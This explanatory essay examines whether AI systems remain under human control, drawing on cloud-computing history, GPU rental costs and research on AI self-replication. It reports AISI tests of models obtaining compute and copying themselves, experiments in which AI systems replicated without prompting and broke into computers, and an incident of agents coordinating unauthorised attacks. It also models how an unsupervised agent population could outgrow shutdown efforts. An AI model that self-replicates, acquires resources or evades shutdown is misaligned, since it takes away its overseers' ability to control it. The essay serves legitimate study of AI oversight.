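Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Boudry and Friederich concede that regulators will find it harder to anticipate what could go wrong with AI, because it has far more uses than an aeroplane and engineers understand it less well.

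The history of servers partly supports each side. Companies stopped approving individual machines largely because it was slow and expensive, and Hendrycks expects oversight of AI to end the same way. But DORA's surveys found no sign that outside approval of software changes prevented failures, so competition may have removed a check that did little good. Amazon also brought back a second reviewer after its AI tool deleted a live system. Companies evidently can restore oversight when its absence harms them, though they have less reason to when it harms others.

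The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels reopened the dispute in 2026. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without them. They object to the comparison with dogs because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers it learned in training) and then cheaply copy and modify it. Many people therefore influence which versions spread. "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology," they write, in a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

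Boudry answers that medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders and no central plan, and were still domesticated. That seems right, since having many breeders is different from having none. But domestication requires each breeder to be able to control their own stock. For AI, this depends on what somebody who rents a computer controls.

### Four kinds of control

People can control which AI systems run in four ways, and the argument that AI is domesticated doesn't need all of them.

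| Kind of control | In the cloud today | Does the domestication argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each machine | Rare, because software approves ordinary launches | No |
| Approving an account or budget | A person usually opens the account and supplies the money | Yes, because otherwise AI systems could supply themselves |
| Setting rules in advance | Quotas and permission policies, often written long before the launch | Yes, wherever copying is automatic |
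| Shutting down afterwards | The owner or the provider can do it once they notice a problem | Yes, because a breeder has to be able to stop a line that goes wrong |

A farmer can keep maize domesticated without approving each plant. It is enough to choose the seed, decide how much land to plant and dig up whatever shouldn't be there.

Boudry and Friederich sometimes claim more than they need. They write that human designers make the decisions "to launch, abort or modify any given digital entity". Their argument requires this only for versions of an AI model, for which it was largely true when they published. It was already false for individual running copies of a program, because Amazon's autoscaling had been launching those for 15 years.

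The difference between copies and versions matters because evolution needs variation. When autoscaling starts forty copies of an approved model, they are all identical, so selection can't favor one over another. Boudry and Friederich say that even feral AI would evolve only if it had a source of variation. Different instructions, different memories or further training could provide one. An agent that can both edit a template and launch machines from it is therefore closer to what worries them than an autoscaling group of any size.

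Starting a server also doesn't by itself start another AI system. The DN42 agent started its machines to scan a network, not to run copies of itself. Most commercial agents are fairly small programs that send text to a model running on computers the model's developer controls. Copying such an agent to a new server copies only the small program, and the developer can still refuse its requests. With an open-weight model, anyone who rents enough GPUs can run both the program and the model, and the developer can't switch them off.

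Hendrycks expects people to lose the second and third kinds of control by giving AIs budgets and power over other AIs. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about the fourth. In their account, the off switch still works, but too much depends on the machines for anyone to press it. Cloud customers already face a small version of this problem, since shutting down services at a spending limit can cost a busy shop more than it saves.

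### What $10,000 rents

In 2007, one of Cisco's standard servers cost $7,000, and several people would have discussed the purchase first. Today, $10,000 rents enough computing to run a very large AI model for several weeks, with no salesperson involved.

One example is a machine with eight H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of a few years ago. GMI Cloud, a smaller provider, charges $2.00 an hour for each GPU, which is close to the $1.93 that GPUPriceBook found for the cheapest H100 in June 2026. AWS charges much more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists $5.97 an hour per GPU for a machine that the customer reserves and pays for in advance. At AWS's lower July price, the money would last about a day longer.

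The newest chips also cost much more than GMI Cloud's H100s. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the listed prices of 75 providers, puts the median for the newest generation at $5.45 in November 2026. IntuitionLabs reports that on-demand prices at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure ran from about $6.88 to $14.24 in September.

| What the customer rents | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $10,000 | How long eight GPUs would run |
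|---|---|---|---|
| H100s from GMI Cloud | $2.00 | 5,000 | 26 days |
| H100s from AWS, paid in advance | $5.97 | 1,675 | 9 days |
| Newest chips at Sarı's median price | $5.45 | 1,835 | 10 days |
| GPUs on demand from the three big clouds | $6.88 to $14.24 | 1,450 to 700 | 8 to 4 days |

Memory limits the size of the model. An H100 has 80 GB, as Cantech's *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* notes, and the model's parameters have to fit with some room to spare for the text it is working on. Leaving a fifth of the memory free gives:

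```
8 GPUs × 80 GB × 0.8 = 512 GB
largest model = 512 GB ÷ bytes per parameter
```

At two bytes per parameter, a common choice, the machine can hold a model with 256 billion parameters. Storing each parameter in one byte raises the limit to about 500 billion, and using half a byte, with some loss of quality, raises it to about a trillion. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. A model twice as large would need two of these machines, so the money would last 13 days instead of 26.

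Open models of this size are not far behind the best. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that they trailed the leading closed models by four to eight months. One copy of a model can also work on many texts at once, so a single machine could probably run dozens of agents.

The same money would pay for very little of the training of such a model from scratch. Even at full speed, an H100 performs 1.8 × 10^22 operations in 5,000 hours, about 1/5,500 of the 10^26 at which Biden's revoked order would have required a report. Eight H100s are only about 1% of the number at which the November 2026 export rules begin to apply. Rules with thresholds like these can cover the training of a large new model, but they were never likely to cover somebody running an existing one.

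The money runs out after 26 days. Keeping the machine on at GMI Cloud's price costs another $384 a day, or about $140,000 a year, so long after the launch, the people who control the money still have a say in whether it keeps running.

### Can AI systems obtain computing themselves?

AISI has tested AI models for the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Its trends report found that success on a set of simplified tasks rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models in summer 2025. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, and worse at setting themselves up on new machines and keeping their access.

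AISI tests each skill separately, using simulated cloud providers and payment companies where it can. A model that fails these tests probably can't copy itself in the real world, but one that passes might still fail there, where it has to do every step in order without anyone noticing. In 2025 AISI thought real-world success unlikely and had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

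Those results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. In spring 2026 AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks. It also found that the length of cyber tasks models can finish alone was doubling faster than before.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 experiment in which they broke into other computers to do it. The 2025 result seems to contradict AISI, unless AISI's "spontaneously" is stricter than "without explicit prompting". It quite possibly is, because a test can lead a model towards copying itself without telling it to.

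*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes a real incident in which agents inside OpenAI's systems shared discoveries on a message board and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations' computers. The paper counts this as a case of agents recruiting AI systems that were already running. No owner of those computers had agreed to any of this, so the incident is a clear exception to the idea that AI runs only where people have let it.

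However, an agent with permission doesn't need to break into anything. In AISI's 2025 tests, models had to show that they could obtain computing. Since then, AWS, Cloudflare and Stripe have automated much of the sign-up process to make it easier for agents. An AI system's access to computing now depends less on its ability and more on whether a person has connected it to an account.

### The case that people are still in control

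An agent that rents a computer normally uses credentials that a person created and money that a person supplied, and that person can withdraw either one. EC2 enforces permission policies no matter what the agent tries to do. If the account owner doesn't act, the provider can suspend the account. Both the owner and the provider can therefore easily switch off an open-weight model on a rented machine, whereas only the owner can easily do so when the model runs on their own computer.

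The largest requests also still go through people. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, compares renting a cluster to trying to buy drugs, which suggests that personal contacts help. An AI system that wanted to train a powerful successor from scratch would need such a cluster, and would have to get past sales staff and a credit check. Boudry and Friederich care most about who decides which new systems to create, and people still decide that for systems that need the largest clusters.

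To work out what it would take for unsupervised AI to spread, Crawley and Tanaka treat the running systems as a population. It loses members when budgets run out, owners revoke access or somebody shuts them down, and it grows only if new systems are added faster than existing ones are lost. Suppose that a fifth of the systems disappear every week, and that each system tries once a week to start another. If fewer than one attempt in five succeeds, the population shrinks. People can therefore stop the spread without catching every copy, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear.

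Cost makes it easier for people to keep control. At $384 a day for each machine, a hundred machines cost $38,400 a day. An unsupervised population of AI systems would have to keep finding that money, and each payment gives a bank, a provider or a cardholder another chance to notice. If the machines were stolen instead, their owners would have a strong reason to investigate.

Boudry thinks feral AI could plausibly arrive at some point, but doubts that even this would be a catastrophe. The closest comparison is with computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without either side winning for good. Defenders against feral AI would also have well-behaved AI to help them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because viruses don't plan and most can't invent a new approach when the old one fails.

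### The case that control has weakened

A person who gives an agent access to a cloud account usually approves a great deal at once. On one of AWS's new projects, a single approval can let a coding tool keep renewing its access for 90 days and start any machines the rules allow during that time. The person may have read those rules carefully, but in many cases will have clicked a button to get unrelated work done. The approval is still consent, and probably enough to make the person pay the bill, but it is weak evidence that anybody chose the particular AI systems that then run.

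More tools now let AI take actions with serious consequences. AISI studied over 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI to financial services and found that those published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let AI carry out transactions instead of only reading data. AISI couldn't check whether the tools worked as described, but the change roughly matches what Hendrycks predicted in 2023 when describing AIs with access to bank accounts.

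Copies of an AI system have also become cheap enough that people can start one without much thought. An engineer can now rent a GPU for an afternoon for less than the price of lunch. Kulveit and colleagues think low copying costs will encourage investors to favour businesses built on AI. Starting one more copy may then become routine, and eventually automatic, as starting one more server did.

The fourth kind of control, shutting a system down afterwards, works only if somebody notices the system. Amazon took nearly five months to notice a failed Claude project that was costing it about $12,000 a day, and providers are also unlikely to notice a model that harms nobody. Shutting down one machine doesn't stop the others it has started. A customer cut off by one provider can also go to another, and Sarı's index alone lists 75 providers.

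Late detection could give agents time to reach a size at which their numbers keep growing. Crawley and Tanaka's model also covers agents that help one another, so that a larger group succeeds more often at adding members. Such a population dies out below a critical size and grows above it, even if the agents gain no new abilities. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't try to predict real numbers. But if it is even roughly right, testing a few agents can't establish that a few thousand would be safe, and a shutdown that would have worked in the first week might fail in the tenth.

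Müller and colleagues add that partial control can make the problem worse. An imperfect attempt to remove evolving AI would favour whatever avoided removal, just as widespread use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. They also doubt that human breeders can always tell what they are breeding. Developers mostly judge a complex AI system by how it behaves in tests, which can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

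Boudry accepts the point about antibiotics and agrees that AI agents that replicate themselves in the wild should probably be illegal. The disagreement is mainly about how close such agents are. Boudry thinks current methods are nowhere near producing them, while Müller and colleagues argue that the stakes are too high to wait and see.

The evidence from cloud computing suggests that Boudry and Friederich are still right about most AI systems. People decide which models to develop and can usually cut off the agents that use them. Boudry and Friederich's claim is weakest for an open-weight model running on rented GPUs under an account its owner no longer monitors. A model can end up running this way without anyone breaking a rule, and no provider publishes how often this happens.

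Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. Cloud records could provide part of the data. AWS's audit log shows which role launched each machine, so a company could count the machines that other machines had started. But the log doesn't record whether those machines are running an AI model or whether anyone still wants them.
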